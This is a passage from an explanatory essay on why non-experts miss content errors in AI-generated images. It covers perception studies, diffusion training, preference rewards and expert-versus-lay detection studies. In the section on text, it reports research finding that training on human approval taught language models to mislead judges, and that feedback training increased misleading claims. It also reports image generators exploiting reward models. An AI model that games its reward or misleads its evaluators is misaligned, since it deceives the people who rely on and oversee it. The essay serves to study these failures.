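The experts noticed relevant changes only slightly faster than the mechanics students. Converted back from the logarithms that the researchers averaged, typical times were about 2.0 seconds for the graduate students, 2.1 for the mechanics students and 2.8 for the education students. On irrelevant changes, the graduate students were, if anything, slightly slower than the mechanics students, at 2.4 seconds against 2.3. So the experts weren't faster at noticing changes in general. Their knowledge seems to have affected the order in which they searched the diagram, and students partway through the same course already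 searched in much the same way.

The education students missed only about 5% of the changes, whether or not the changes affected the physics, so they were able to see the differences. But Morphew and colleagues had told everyone to look for a change, and the flicker showed them both versions. Someone reviewing a generated picture usually has neither the warning nor a correct version to compare it with.

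Feil and Mestre left out the warning in an earlier experiment, *Change blindness as a means of studying expertise in physics* (2010). They showed people a diagram, asked them to explain the solution to a question about it, and swapped the diagram for an altered one while each person was distracted. According to Morphew and colleagues, experts noticed the swap only when it significantly changed the physics. Novices didn't notice, apart from those who had shown a deep understanding of the original situation.

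Nobody had told the experts to check anything. They noticed the new diagram because it no longer fitted the explanation they were giving. This suggests that experts look more closely because the scene has already stopped making sense to them, and that a lay viewer who doesn't understand the scene gets no such signal. But the people in this experiment were working hard on the diagram, and an expert who is idly scrolling may not do as well.

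### Why the viewer feels no doubt

People tend not to know that their memory of bicycles is sketchy, so they may not look more carefully or ask a cyclist. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this problem the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. Next they tried a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could answer correctly, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings had fallen.

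People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia finds out as soon as they try to name it, but someone asked how a bicycle works can answer one of several easier questions instead. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Rozenblit and Keil also suspected that visible parts make the illusion worse, because people mistake being able to see a mechanism for understanding it. Although 40% of Lawson's first group failed the test, the group's rating of its own knowledge of bicycles fell only from 4.6 out of 7 to 4.5.

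A non-surfer can name every visible part of a picture of a surfer. By this reasoning, they would feel that they understood the picture, though nobody in these studies rated their understanding of waves or of generated images.

Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain how a zip works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. This later result complicates the usual explanation that people lower their ratings because they have found a specific gap in their knowledge. Trying to explain something seems to make people more modest in general. A reviewer who has just failed to explain a zip might also be more cautious about a surfing picture, but would still not know which part of it to question.

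### Does ignorance hide itself?

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that the skills needed to do something well are often the same skills needed to judge whether it has been done well, in "one's own or anyone else's" work. People without the skill therefore suffer a *dual burden* of making mistakes and being unable to recognise them.

On their logic test, for example, the lowest-scoring quarter of students averaged 10 correct answers out of 20 and the highest-scoring quarter averaged 17, yet both groups guessed that they had got about 14, according to Scientific American. Aronson recounts in the *BMJ* that the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd.

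Critics replied that this pattern could appear even if everybody were equally bad at judging themselves. If every student guesses 14, those who scored 10 have overestimated by four and those who scored 17 have underestimated by three, although neither group had better insight. Luck adds to the effect because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day, so a self-estimate that reflects their usual ability looks inflated. This is *regression to the mean*, and it is strongest when researchers use the same test both to sort people by skill and to measure how wrong their estimates were.

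Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, answered that the pattern shrinks but survives when researchers sort people on a separate measure, as Feld and colleagues did with economics students' earlier grades. He also cited two studies, each with more than 3,500 people, in which the best-fitting statistical model was one where poor performers were worse at judging their own answers. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, accepted both results but thought they proved little. Separate measures don't remove regression to the mean, because it occurs between any two imperfectly related measures. The better model improved the fit only slightly, at the extremes of ability.

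McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) then tested the dual-burden account more directly in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They had 151 current or former university students solve 90 visual puzzles and rate their confidence after each one, and they measured skill with a separate set of 48 puzzles. The weaker solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But they were also less confident than the strong solvers, and the difference in insight didn't produce the familiar pattern of overestimation. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, a re-analysis of data on self-assessed intelligence, also failed to support the original claim. Aronson puts the share of people who are "unskilled and unaware" at about 5%.

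The two sides disagree less on the points that matter for checking generated content. McIntosh and Della Sala expect that the weakest performers will often be the least able to tell their successes from their failures. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can hardly know which answers are right. Kruger and Dunning also found that students who were poor at grammar were less accurate at grading other people's grammar, a task closer to a reviewer's job than estimating one's own score. The popular idea that ignorance makes people especially sure of themselves remains doubtful. A lay reviewer can be modest about their knowledge of surfing and still approve a faulty wave, because general modesty doesn't reveal the specific error.

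One of Dunning's examples closely resembles reviewing a video. In a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate a patient, 36 failed the assessment, and only three of those realised they had failed. After they watched a recording of themselves, the number rose to 17, which still left more than half unaware of their failure. However, the students had an obvious motive to judge themselves kindly, which a stranger reviewing the recording would not have.

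Both sides also accept that false beliefs can make people genuinely overconfident. Dunning describes asking people what £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% compound interest. The answer is £265. People who think money grows in a straight line say £200 and are quite sure of it, while those with no theory are more aware that they don't know. A viewer who has picked up the false rule about giant waves and jet skis may be just as sure of a wrong answer, while someone who knew nothing about surfing might hesitate.

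### From one subject to the next

Experts notice these errors in their own field and could learn from them to distrust the same source on other subjects. The novelist Michael Crichton thought people fail to do this. In a 2002 talk called *Why Speculate?*, he described reading a newspaper article on a subject he knew well, seeing that the journalist had misunderstood it, and then turning the page and trusting the next article. He called this "Gell-Mann amnesia" because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and joked that a famous name would make the idea seem more important.

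Crichton made this remark in a talk and offered no measurements. Forgetting may not be the right explanation. A bicycle mechanic who has just rejected the REI picture may remember it clearly and suspect the next generated picture, of a ship, but accept it anyway because he sees nothing specific to object to. It is also unclear how much a mistake in one subject should count against another, since a generator could be poor at bicycles and good at ships. An experiment could test Crichton's idea by showing experts an error in their own field and then measuring whether they check material from other fields more closely.

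### Not noticing and not caring

Robbins asks whether the admirers of the impossible houses failed to notice the errors or didn't care about them, and she guesses that both were true. Their comments don't distinguish the two, because someone who saw the staircase and liked the kitchen anyway would write the same compliment as someone who never saw the staircase. Not caring can also be sensible, since a person collecting ideas for a colour scheme can still use a picture in which the stairs lead nowhere.

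Robbins also reports that people do little better than chance at telling real images from synthetic ones. Judging authenticity is different from spotting a domain error, so this finding doesn't settle the matter either. A commenter could know that a machine had made the house without noticing the second sink, or notice the sink and assume a careless architect had put it there.

An experimenter could separate them by offering viewers a reward for finding something wrong. Those who had seen the staircase and not cared would report it immediately, and those who had just been scrolling would probably find it once they had a reason to look. The reward might do very little to help viewers find a domain error. Lawson's second group was encouraged to think about how a bicycle works, and 43% of them still chose the wrong chain.

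## Why generators make errors that outsiders cannot see

Image generators sometimes draw a bicycle's chain on the left, and people miss the error because they don't know the chain belongs on the right. Generators get such details wrong partly because of how they learn from pictures. People then make the problem worse when they select output, because most of those who rate it during training or choose what to publish can't see this kind of error.

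### Learning from pictures and captions

Developers train an image generator on a huge collection of captioned pictures. In a *diffusion model*, a common type of generator, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The program then adjusts the model to slightly reduce its average error. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and a user's request and remove the noise in steps until a new picture is left.

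Captions of surfing pictures tend to leave out what a surfer would notice. An early automatic captioning system at the University of Toronto described one picture as "a man riding a surfboard on top of a wave". The nearest caption in its training data mentioned raised hands and a small wave, but not which foot was in front or which way the wave was breaking. Surfers' own captions can be just as uninformative, because they often name the beach and praise the wave but leave out its direction, which other surfers can see. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) describes the general problem that training captions cover only part of a picture or describe it inaccurately.

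Many developers now use AI models to write longer captions. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) showed that this improved a generator overall, but left open whether detailed captions on one narrow subject, such as hair styles or clothing, would teach a generator that subject. *i1* (2026), which describes an open image model trained on machine-written captions, found that several captions per picture worked better than one.

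A longer caption helps less if the captioner doesn't know the field. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, report that people and AI models sometimes mistake a hand on the right side of the frame for the subject's right hand when it is the left. A captioner who made the same mistake with feet would label a surfer riding left foot forward (regular) as riding right foot forward (goofy). The researchers spent a year building a precise vocabulary with more than 100 film-makers and other video professionals, and had trained people correct machine-written captions. A video generator they tuned on such captions gave users finer control over camera movement, lens and framing. These improvements concern film-making. They suggest that captions using surfers' vocabulary might improve generated waves, but the study didn't test this.

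Captions can't be the whole explanation, because photographs show the leash on a surfer's rear ankle whether or not anyone mentions it, and a model could in principle learn the rule from the pictures alone. Training probably makes this harder by averaging the prediction error over the whole picture. In a hypothetical million-pixel picture where the leash covers 500 pixels, a completely wrong leash affects only 0.05% of the pixels in the average, while a slightly wrong sky affects far more. Many generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which changes the arithmetic but probably not the conclusion. This explanation is inferred from how the method works and is not a measured result.

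Generators also get small details wrong when those details rarely appear in training images. Surfboard fins are one example. Many of the photographs that show them are of boards lying upside down, which may be why Midjourney put fins on the deck. Some training practices could also teach mistakes. Developers often mirror pictures at random to get more use out of a collection. If they mirror half the pictures, half the bicycles will have the chain on the left instead of the right.

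A generator can also learn that foam, a curling lip and a rider usually appear together without learning why each appears where it does. Its training rewards a picture that resembles typical surfing photographs, and a curl in the usual part of the frame looks typical even where the water is too flat to break. Generators learn even less about subjects that seldom appear in their training data, which *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) gives as the reason they fail on uncommon subjects.

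### Rewarding what people like

Developers often follow this training with a second stage based on human preferences. People compare two pictures made from the same request and vote for the one they prefer, rather than judging whether either is authentic or accurate. The developer trains a *reward model* to predict these votes, then adjusts the generator to make pictures that score highly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model built on about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators.

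The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives each picture a score *r*. The predicted chance that a voter prefers picture A to picture B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two surfing pictures differ only in which ankle the leash is on, and no voter can tell which is right, the votes split evenly. The two scores are then equal, and the generator gains nothing by drawing the leash correctly. If 2% of voters are surfers who always choose the correct picture and the rest split evenly, the correct picture wins 51% of the votes, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.04. If 95% of voters reject a sixth finger, the difference is 2.9. Training can also encourage an error if non-surfers like a big curl wherever it appears, because a wave with the lip in the wrong place can then win the vote.

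Developers can supplement votes with other scores. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* combines the preference score with separate scores that reward requested content and penalise unwanted additions. These separate scores should catch a missing surfboard, but probably not a leash on the wrong ankle, because few people would think to mention the ankle in their request.

Preference training doesn't reliably remove even visible faults. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators tuned on various reward models tended to produce pictures that scored highly despite having artefacts. Adding a small reward model, trained on a small curated set of examples to penalise artefacts, reduced the problem. A developer could try the same for domain errors, but would need someone from each field to label the examples.

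### What lay review leaves behind

The same selection happens when people choose which pictures to publish. Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures, of which 20 have an artefact and another 20 have a domain error. Lay reviewers catch 90% of the artefacts and 20% of the domain errors, and throw away every picture they flag.

| | Before review | Thrown away | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with an artefact | 20 | 18 | 2 |
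| Pictures with a domain error | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Sound pictures | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| All pictures | 100 | 22 | 78 |

Domain errors made up half of the faults before the review and 16 of the remaining 18, or 89%, after it. The review was still worth doing, since it cut the share of faulty pictures from 40% to 23%. But the share of pictures with a domain error rose slightly, from 20% of the raw output to 21% of the published pictures.

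The example leaves out pictures with both faults, where reviewers would remove some domain errors by accident when they rejected the pictures for their artefacts. It also assumes that reviewers never reject a sound picture, but rejecting some would not change the 89%. The hit rates are invented, though the result depends only weakly on the lower one. If reviewers caught 60% of the domain errors instead of 20%, eight would remain, which is still 80% of the surviving faults. The share would return to half only if reviewers caught domain errors as often as artefacts.

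Repeating the process increases the imbalance. Suppose a developer trained the next model on the 78 surviving pictures, and it reproduced their faults at the same rates. A new batch of 100 would contain about three artefacts and 21 domain errors. After the same review, domain errors would make up 98% of the surviving faults. Real training is more complicated, but developers do use people's choices in a similar way.

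### The parallel with text

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training text models on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the text counterpart of the preference training described above.) When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being right, correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell.

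In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the experiment may explain much of the main result. In one task, the model answered questions about a story and argued for its answer. The program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received no story at all. After Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repaired only one of the experiments and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They still accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

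These bugs make the experiment a poor guide to how companies normally train text models. However, a judge assessing an answer without seeing the story is in much the same position as a lay reviewer assessing a wave. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the missing information again, the model's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, but it learned little beyond guessing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence of the risk. In its tests, training on feedback raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80% but also increased misleading language, including unsupported claims.

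### Grading pictures for correctness

Several recent benchmarks test how often generators get the content wrong. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 exam-style drawing tasks across ten subjects, from chemistry to music. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted yes-or-no questions for each drawing, such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms, and people refined them. GPT-5 also graded the generated pictures, using a correct drawing for reference. When five experts rated 250 of the pictures, GPT-5's partial-credit scores correlated with their ratings at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

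Under the strict score, a picture passes only if every point is right and the lettering and layout are nearly perfect. Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 70.2% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 passed 42.5%. Both had near-perfect spelling and readability, so most of their failures must have come from wrong content or inconsistent parts. A reviewer looking only for garbled text would have accepted nearly all of them. Nano Banana Pro did best in history, at 97.6%, and worst in mathematics, at 55.6%.

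Wang and colleagues doubt that missing knowledge explains every failure. In one history task, the open model FLUX.2 dev highlighted Egypt, Iran, India and China correctly but couldn't put the right graphics inside them. That error looks more like trouble turning knowledge into a drawing than a lack of knowledge.

Automatic scores that developers commonly use can miss these errors. One of them, VQAScore, measures how well a picture matches its description, but it correlated at only 0.18 with the GenExam experts' ratings. *FAGER* (2026) gives an example in which VQAScore rated incorrect pictures of an ethanol molecule above the correct one, so a developer who used the score to choose among them would have picked an incorrect picture.

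For *Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 61 annotators, mostly graduate students, wrote 1,253 video-generation tasks in 60 subjects, along with guides and marking scales. Each task describes only the starting scene, so the generator has to predict what should happen next. People trained in the relevant discipline rated each generator's videos on a set of 150 tasks, from 1 to 5, and an AI judge graded them separately. The table gives the human ratings for four of the 16 generators.

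| Generator | Released | Visual quality | Scientific correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora-2 (OpenAI) | September 2025 | 3.40 | 2.24 |
| Veo-3.1 (Google) | October 2025 | 3.53 | 2.37 |
| Gemini-Omni-Flash (Google) | June 2026 | 3.76 | 3.06 |
| MiniMax-H3 (MiniMax) | August 2026 | 3.64 | 1.54 |

Gemini-Omni-Flash scored highest for scientific correctness. MiniMax-H3's videos looked almost as good but scored about half as much on the science. They also looked better than those from Sora-2, an older generator whose videos were more often correct, so visual quality is a poor guide to scientific accuracy. Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors into missed instructions, events that break scientific principles, and faults such as objects changing illogically over time.

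Non-experts also rated the videos without a guide, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.83 for visual quality and 0.68 for scientific correctness. This supports the assumption that lay reviewers see visual faults more reliably than scientific ones, but the gap is smaller than 90% against 20%. These correlations aren't hit rates, though, and some of the agreement on science may come from generators that do well on both visual quality and science. When non-experts used the experts' guides, the correlation for science rose to 0.83.

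*MotionCoach* (2026) comes closer to surfing. Its 314 tasks involve editing videos of dance, sport and martial arts, and each lists two to five points of technique, such as turning the supporting foot outward in a roundhouse kick. The researchers matched raters to activities they knew. The raters compared two versions of one editing system, so their choices don't show how often generators get technique wrong. A similar list for a surfing video could include the leash, stance and position on the wave.

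In October, *GenOlympiad* (2026) tested newer image models on harder tasks, covering areas including symbols, calculation and physical consistency. Nano Banana Pro was again the best, but its strict score was only 23.9, compared with 70.2 in GenExam. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. The gap between the two benchmarks illustrates how heavily such scores depend on the choice of tasks. A magazine can't use either benchmark to predict how many of its surfing pictures will be wrong.

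### Models that reason or search before drawing

Some newer systems plan what a picture will contain before they draw it, and this seems to prevent many errors. Nano Banana Pro, which leads both image benchmarks, is one of them. *GenOlympiad* tested planning more directly by having GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, rewrite each request before it went to GPT-Image-2.5. The strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 with no change to the image model. Rewriting the requests with another model, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference.

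Rewriting the request greatly improved calculation and lettering but did very little for spatial and three-dimensional reasoning. For a surfing image, a language model can add "leash on the rear ankle" to the request, but putting the lip beside the steepest part of the wave is a spatial problem that a longer request may not solve. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting also helped with video, raising the scientific correctness scores of two open models by 23% and 52%, but the better one still scored well below the leading commercial generator.

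Search can supply what the model never learned. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) argues that planning can improve how the parts of a picture fit together but can't replace missing knowledge. The system in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* finds reference pictures on the live web and passes them to the generator, which should help with a new surfboard or an obscure beach. The system still has to choose the right reference from many similar ones, and someone who doesn't know the subject may not notice if it picks the wrong one.

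Checking the finished picture has been less dependable. *Banana100* (2026) reports that Nano Banana Pro compares its output with the request and occasionally starts again, but its assessment is usually fully confident even when the picture fails completely. Outside facts seem to help. *FAGER* checks a picture with questions based on facts and reference images, and feeding the answers back to the generator made its pictures more accurate.

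### Are domain errors falling as fast as artefacts?

Generators are improving in correctness as well as appearance, and on some tests their correctness scores have recently risen faster. On Sci-VBench, Google's Gemini-Omni-Flash scored 0.23 higher than Google's Veo-3.1 for visual quality and 0.69 higher for scientific correctness. GPT-Image-1 passed 13.1% of the GenExam tasks, and its successor GPT-Image-1.5 passed more than three times as many.

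Generators make errors that outsiders cannot see partly because appearance has less room to improve than accuracy. *RS-Gen* (2026) reports results on picture-editing tasks that require reasoning about time, cause, space and logic. GPT-Image-1 and the later GPT-Image-2 both scored 94.9 out of 100 for visual plausibility, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 49.4%. The newer model therefore still got about half the tasks wrong, in pictures that mostly looked fine. Many of these mistakes are probably common-sense errors, so the figures don't measure domain errors alone.

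Artefacts haven't declined evenly either. *MagicMirror* (2025) found that newer image models generally produced fewer of them, but the older FLUX.1-dev did better than Seedream 3.0, whose richer images left more room for errors. *Physion-Eval* (2026), which looked at everyday physics in generated video, found that obvious faults were still very common. People could identify glitches in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones. Untrained viewers detected these glitches reliably, so lay reviewers still have plenty of visible reasons to reject a generated video.

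None of these studies counts artefacts and domain errors separately in the same pictures from successive generators, so they can't show which kind is falling faster. They do suggest that content errors make up a growing share of the errors in still images from the best models. The evidence for a similar shift in video is much weaker.

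## Experts and lay people checking images

Several experiments have shown experts and non-experts the same images to measure how much better experts are at checking them. Nearly all tested authenticity judgements, and there is much less evidence on accuracy judgements.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Psychologists calculate sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

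d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The *criterion*, c, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to flag anything:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

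The formulas are based on a model in which every picture gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, and faulty pictures give a stronger one on average. The impressions from sound pictures and those from faulty pictures form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The distance between their peaks is d′, which is 0 for someone who is only guessing. The reviewer flags every picture whose impression is above some threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive for a reviewer who tends to let pictures pass and negative for one who tends to flag them.

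Here are three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 10% | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Lay reviewer | 30% | 20% | −0.52 − (−0.84) = 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Suspicious lay reviewer | 60% | 50% | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 | −0.13 |

A lay reviewer who catches more errors is not necessarily a better checker, because they may also reject more sound pictures. Suppose a suspicious lay reviewer, a trusting one and an expert each check 100 pictures, of which 10 are faulty. The suspicious reviewer finds six of the 10 errors but also rejects 45 of the 90 sound pictures. The trusting reviewer finds three errors and rejects 18 sound pictures, while the expert finds eight errors and rejects nine sound pictures.

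Suspicion has shifted the criterion (how readily the reviewer flags a picture) without improving sensitivity (how well they tell flawed pictures from sound ones). To match the expert's hit rate just by flagging more, the trusting reviewer would have to reject 70% of the sound pictures. A warning that "some of these may be AI" can also shift only the criterion, because it makes people more willing to object without teaching them to spot errors such as a misplaced lip on a wave.

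### How the public does

Microsoft ran an online game, the "Real or Not Quiz", in which people judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players worldwide. The players were right 62% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6 if half of the pictures were real and both kinds of mistake were equally common.

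Players did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes, so pictures of surf would probably be hard for them too. The quiz was open to anyone, and some players were presumably photographers or artists, so the results are a baseline for the public rather than strictly for lay reviewers.

The rates that Kamali and colleagues measured in their online experiment give a much higher d′, of about 1.35. The two experiments used different pictures, though, so Kamali's participants may not have been more perceptive than Microsoft's players. To measure the value of expertise, researchers therefore have to give experts and lay people the same pictures, rather than use a lay score from one experiment as the baseline for experts in another.

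### Artists judging generated art

Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, tested whether people could tell human art from AI-generated images. They collected 280 works from 53 artists in seven styles, including watercolour, anime and photography. They automatically captioned some of these works and fed the captions to five image generators to make 350 pictures on similar subjects. They cropped out signatures, which could have identified the human works, and excluded participants' answers about pictures they had seen before.

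Each participant judged 20 pictures. The 177 ordinary participants came from a paid online panel, and the 3,803 professional artists were volunteers recruited through social media. The third group was 13 professional artists the researchers already knew to be experienced at identifying AI images.

The ordinary participants caught 59% of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged 41% of the human ones, for a d′ of 0.47. The professional artists caught 75% and wrongly flagged 24%, for a d′ of 1.38. The 13 specialists caught 85% and wrongly flagged 21%, for a d′ of 1.87. These rates leave out "not sure" answers. The criterion was close to zero in all three groups, so a greater tendency to call pictures AI-generated doesn't explain the artists' better detection.

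Knowledge of art probably explains much of the difference between the public and the professional artists, but motivation may explain some of it. The artists volunteered for a study of AI art, so they probably cared about the subject, and they spent longer on the pictures than the paid participants did. Knowledge of art alone is less likely to explain why the 13 specialists did better still, because the researchers had chosen them for their practice at spotting generated images.

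That kind of practice may go out of date. The 13 specialists caught 65% of the pictures from Adobe Firefly, then the newest of the generators, while the other professionals caught 75%. Ha and colleagues thought the specialists had grown used to the faults of more popular generators. But the 65% comes from only about two dozen answers, so the reversal could be due to chance.

The artists' advantage also varied with the style of the picture. On cartoons, the artists were right 82% of the time and the public 64%. On oil and acrylic paintings, the figures were 66% and 57%, so the gap was half as wide.

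The researchers then gave the 13 specialists the six generated pictures that had fooled the other professionals most often and asked what was wrong with them. Some of the answers were about faults that many people could see with help, such as strands of hair flowing in opposite directions. Others needed knowledge of materials. A sketch had lines that looked like neither pencil nor charcoal. A watercolour had white marks on top of dark ones, though watercolour is transparent and a painter normally gets white by leaving the paper bare. (Some painters do add highlights in opaque white paint, so a reviewer who applied this rule strictly would reject some genuine work.)

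These answers describe real domain errors, but the specialists knew that all six pictures were generated and had been asked to find fault with them. The exercise therefore can't show how often they would have noticed the same errors unprompted.

The hit rates are now mainly of historical interest because they come from Midjourney v6, DALL-E 3 and other generators of that period, and newer models may avoid some of the faults the artists relied on. Ha and colleagues expected expert knowledge of materials and technique to remain useful as generators improved, but they didn't test that.

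### Photographers, designers and genuine pictures

Professional experience with images in general seems to help less. Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, tested 71 visual professionals and 90 other people. The professionals had studied or worked for at least two years in a field such as photography, film, graphic design or advertising. Everyone saw 24 generated pictures and eight human-made ones from a stock library. All the pictures dated from March 2024, so these results are also dated.

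The professionals caught 62% of the generated pictures, and the other participants caught 60%. The groups differed more on the human-made pictures: the professionals wrongly flagged 17% of them, and the others 25%. That gives a d′ of 1.25 for the professionals and 0.93 for the others.

Most of the professionals' advantage therefore came from accepting human-made pictures as genuine, the skill people lacked when they doubted real surf photographs. But there were only eight human-made pictures, so one or two odd ones could have changed the result considerably.

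Most of these professionals were still laypeople in the subjects the pictures showed. Their expertise was in how people make pictures, which is more useful for judging where a picture came from than for finding errors in what it shows.

The same experiment shows how a hit rate can mislead on its own. Participants caught 66% of the generated landscapes but only 54% of the generated portraits, which seems to contradict the Microsoft quiz. However, they also flagged 32% of the genuine landscapes and only 20% of the genuine portraits. This gives a d′ of 0.88 for landscapes and 0.94 for portraits, so people were more suspicious of landscapes but no better at judging them. The comparison is rough because each category had only two genuine pictures.

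### Tissue under the microscope

Almost everyone has seen thousands of faces and landscapes, so even the lay participants in those experiments have plenty of relevant experience. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) used microscope images of stained mouse kidney tissue, which most people have never seen. They made artificial versions with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

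The participants were 816 students at German universities, of whom 526 had experience with such images from their biomedical training and 290 had none. The two groups were of similar age. Each student saw eight genuine and eight generated images and knew to expect fakes.

The trained students were right 69% of the time and the untrained students 55%. Both groups made the two kinds of mistake about equally often. Their hit and false-alarm rates were 69% and 31% for the trained students, and 55% and 46% for the untrained ones, which gives a d′ of 1.01 against 0.23. (The few images that students skipped count as mistakes here.)

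The untrained students had slight success even though they had no knowledge of tissue. Hartung and colleagues assumed that the fakes looked generally artificial.

Ten trained students classified all 16 images correctly, and no untrained student did. The researchers would have expected only about two perfect scores if every trained student had average ability, so some were probably much better than others. Most of the trained students were undergraduates, and the researchers acknowledged that an experienced pathologist might do better than the group's average.

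The trained students' advantage did not change significantly when the fakes improved. The researchers had tuned the generator on three genuine images to make one set of fakes and on 15 to make another, and both groups found the second set harder to identify. Image generators have improved far more since then than they did between those two sets, so the advantage could still shrink against current ones.

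### Radiologists and generated scans

Recent studies of radiologists use newer generators but don't include a lay group, so they can't show how much of the radiologists' performance comes from their expertise.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to judge 1,600 chest X-rays each. Of these, 320 were real and 1,280 came from two recent general-purpose generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. The radiologists had between four and 20 years of experience, and nobody told them how many X-rays were fake.

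The radiologists caught 45% of the generated X-rays and wrongly flagged 8% of the real ones. They classified about 55% of the whole set correctly, whereas calling every X-ray generated would have been correct about 80% of the time, because about 80% of the set was generated. Their d′ of 1.31 is a fairer measure, and it shows that they had some real skill at telling the X-rays apart. Their c of 0.78 means that they strongly preferred to call an X-ray real, which is understandable because their daily work gives them little reason to question where a scan came from.

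The generators made half of the fakes from a written description alone. They made the other half by adding signs of disease to real X-rays of people with no reported abnormality. The radiologists caught 56% of the fakes made from text but only 34% of those made from real X-rays, from which the generators could copy much of the anatomy.

Each radiologist then saw the altered X-rays they had missed, each next to a real X-ray showing the same disease. They picked out the fake about four times in five, when guessing would have been right half the time. Individual results ranged from 61% to 98%. So the missed fakes still contained visible clues, but the radiologists needed something to compare them with.

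Radiologists may do worse still when nobody has mentioned fakes. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment led by Mickael Tordjman with 17 radiologists in six countries. The radiologists first diagnosed 154 X-rays and rated their technical quality, unaware that ChatGPT had made half of them. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual.

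Seven of the 17 radiologists realised that generated X-rays were present, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The release gives this result as 41%, which could be mistaken for the share of fakes that the radiologists caught. The other ten went through 77 fakes without reporting that any were present. Radiologists absorbed in one task have also missed an image of a gorilla in a lung scan. Once the 17 radiologists knew about the fakes, they classified an average of 75% of the X-rays correctly.

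Tordjman's team had made the test harder by screening out fakes with large artefacts or obvious anatomical abnormalities, according to *AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists*, a news report on the experiment. The radiologists therefore had little chance to use their knowledge of anatomy to reject a fake for a domain error such as an impossible skeleton. The remaining clues included very smooth bones, very straight spines and very symmetrical lungs. A very straight spine isn't a mistake in itself, because a real patient can have one.

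Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh asked 182 radiologists to judge 10 real images and 20 generated by a tuned version of Stable Diffusion, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. The radiologists caught 75% of the generated images and wrongly flagged about 17% of the real ones, for a d′ of 1.65.

Years of experience made no difference in this study or in Tordjman's. Radiologists did slightly better when their specialism matched the image. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* reports 80.7% accuracy for those with a matching specialism and 76.9% for the rest. In Tordjman's experiment, radiologists who specialise in bones and joints did better than their colleagues.

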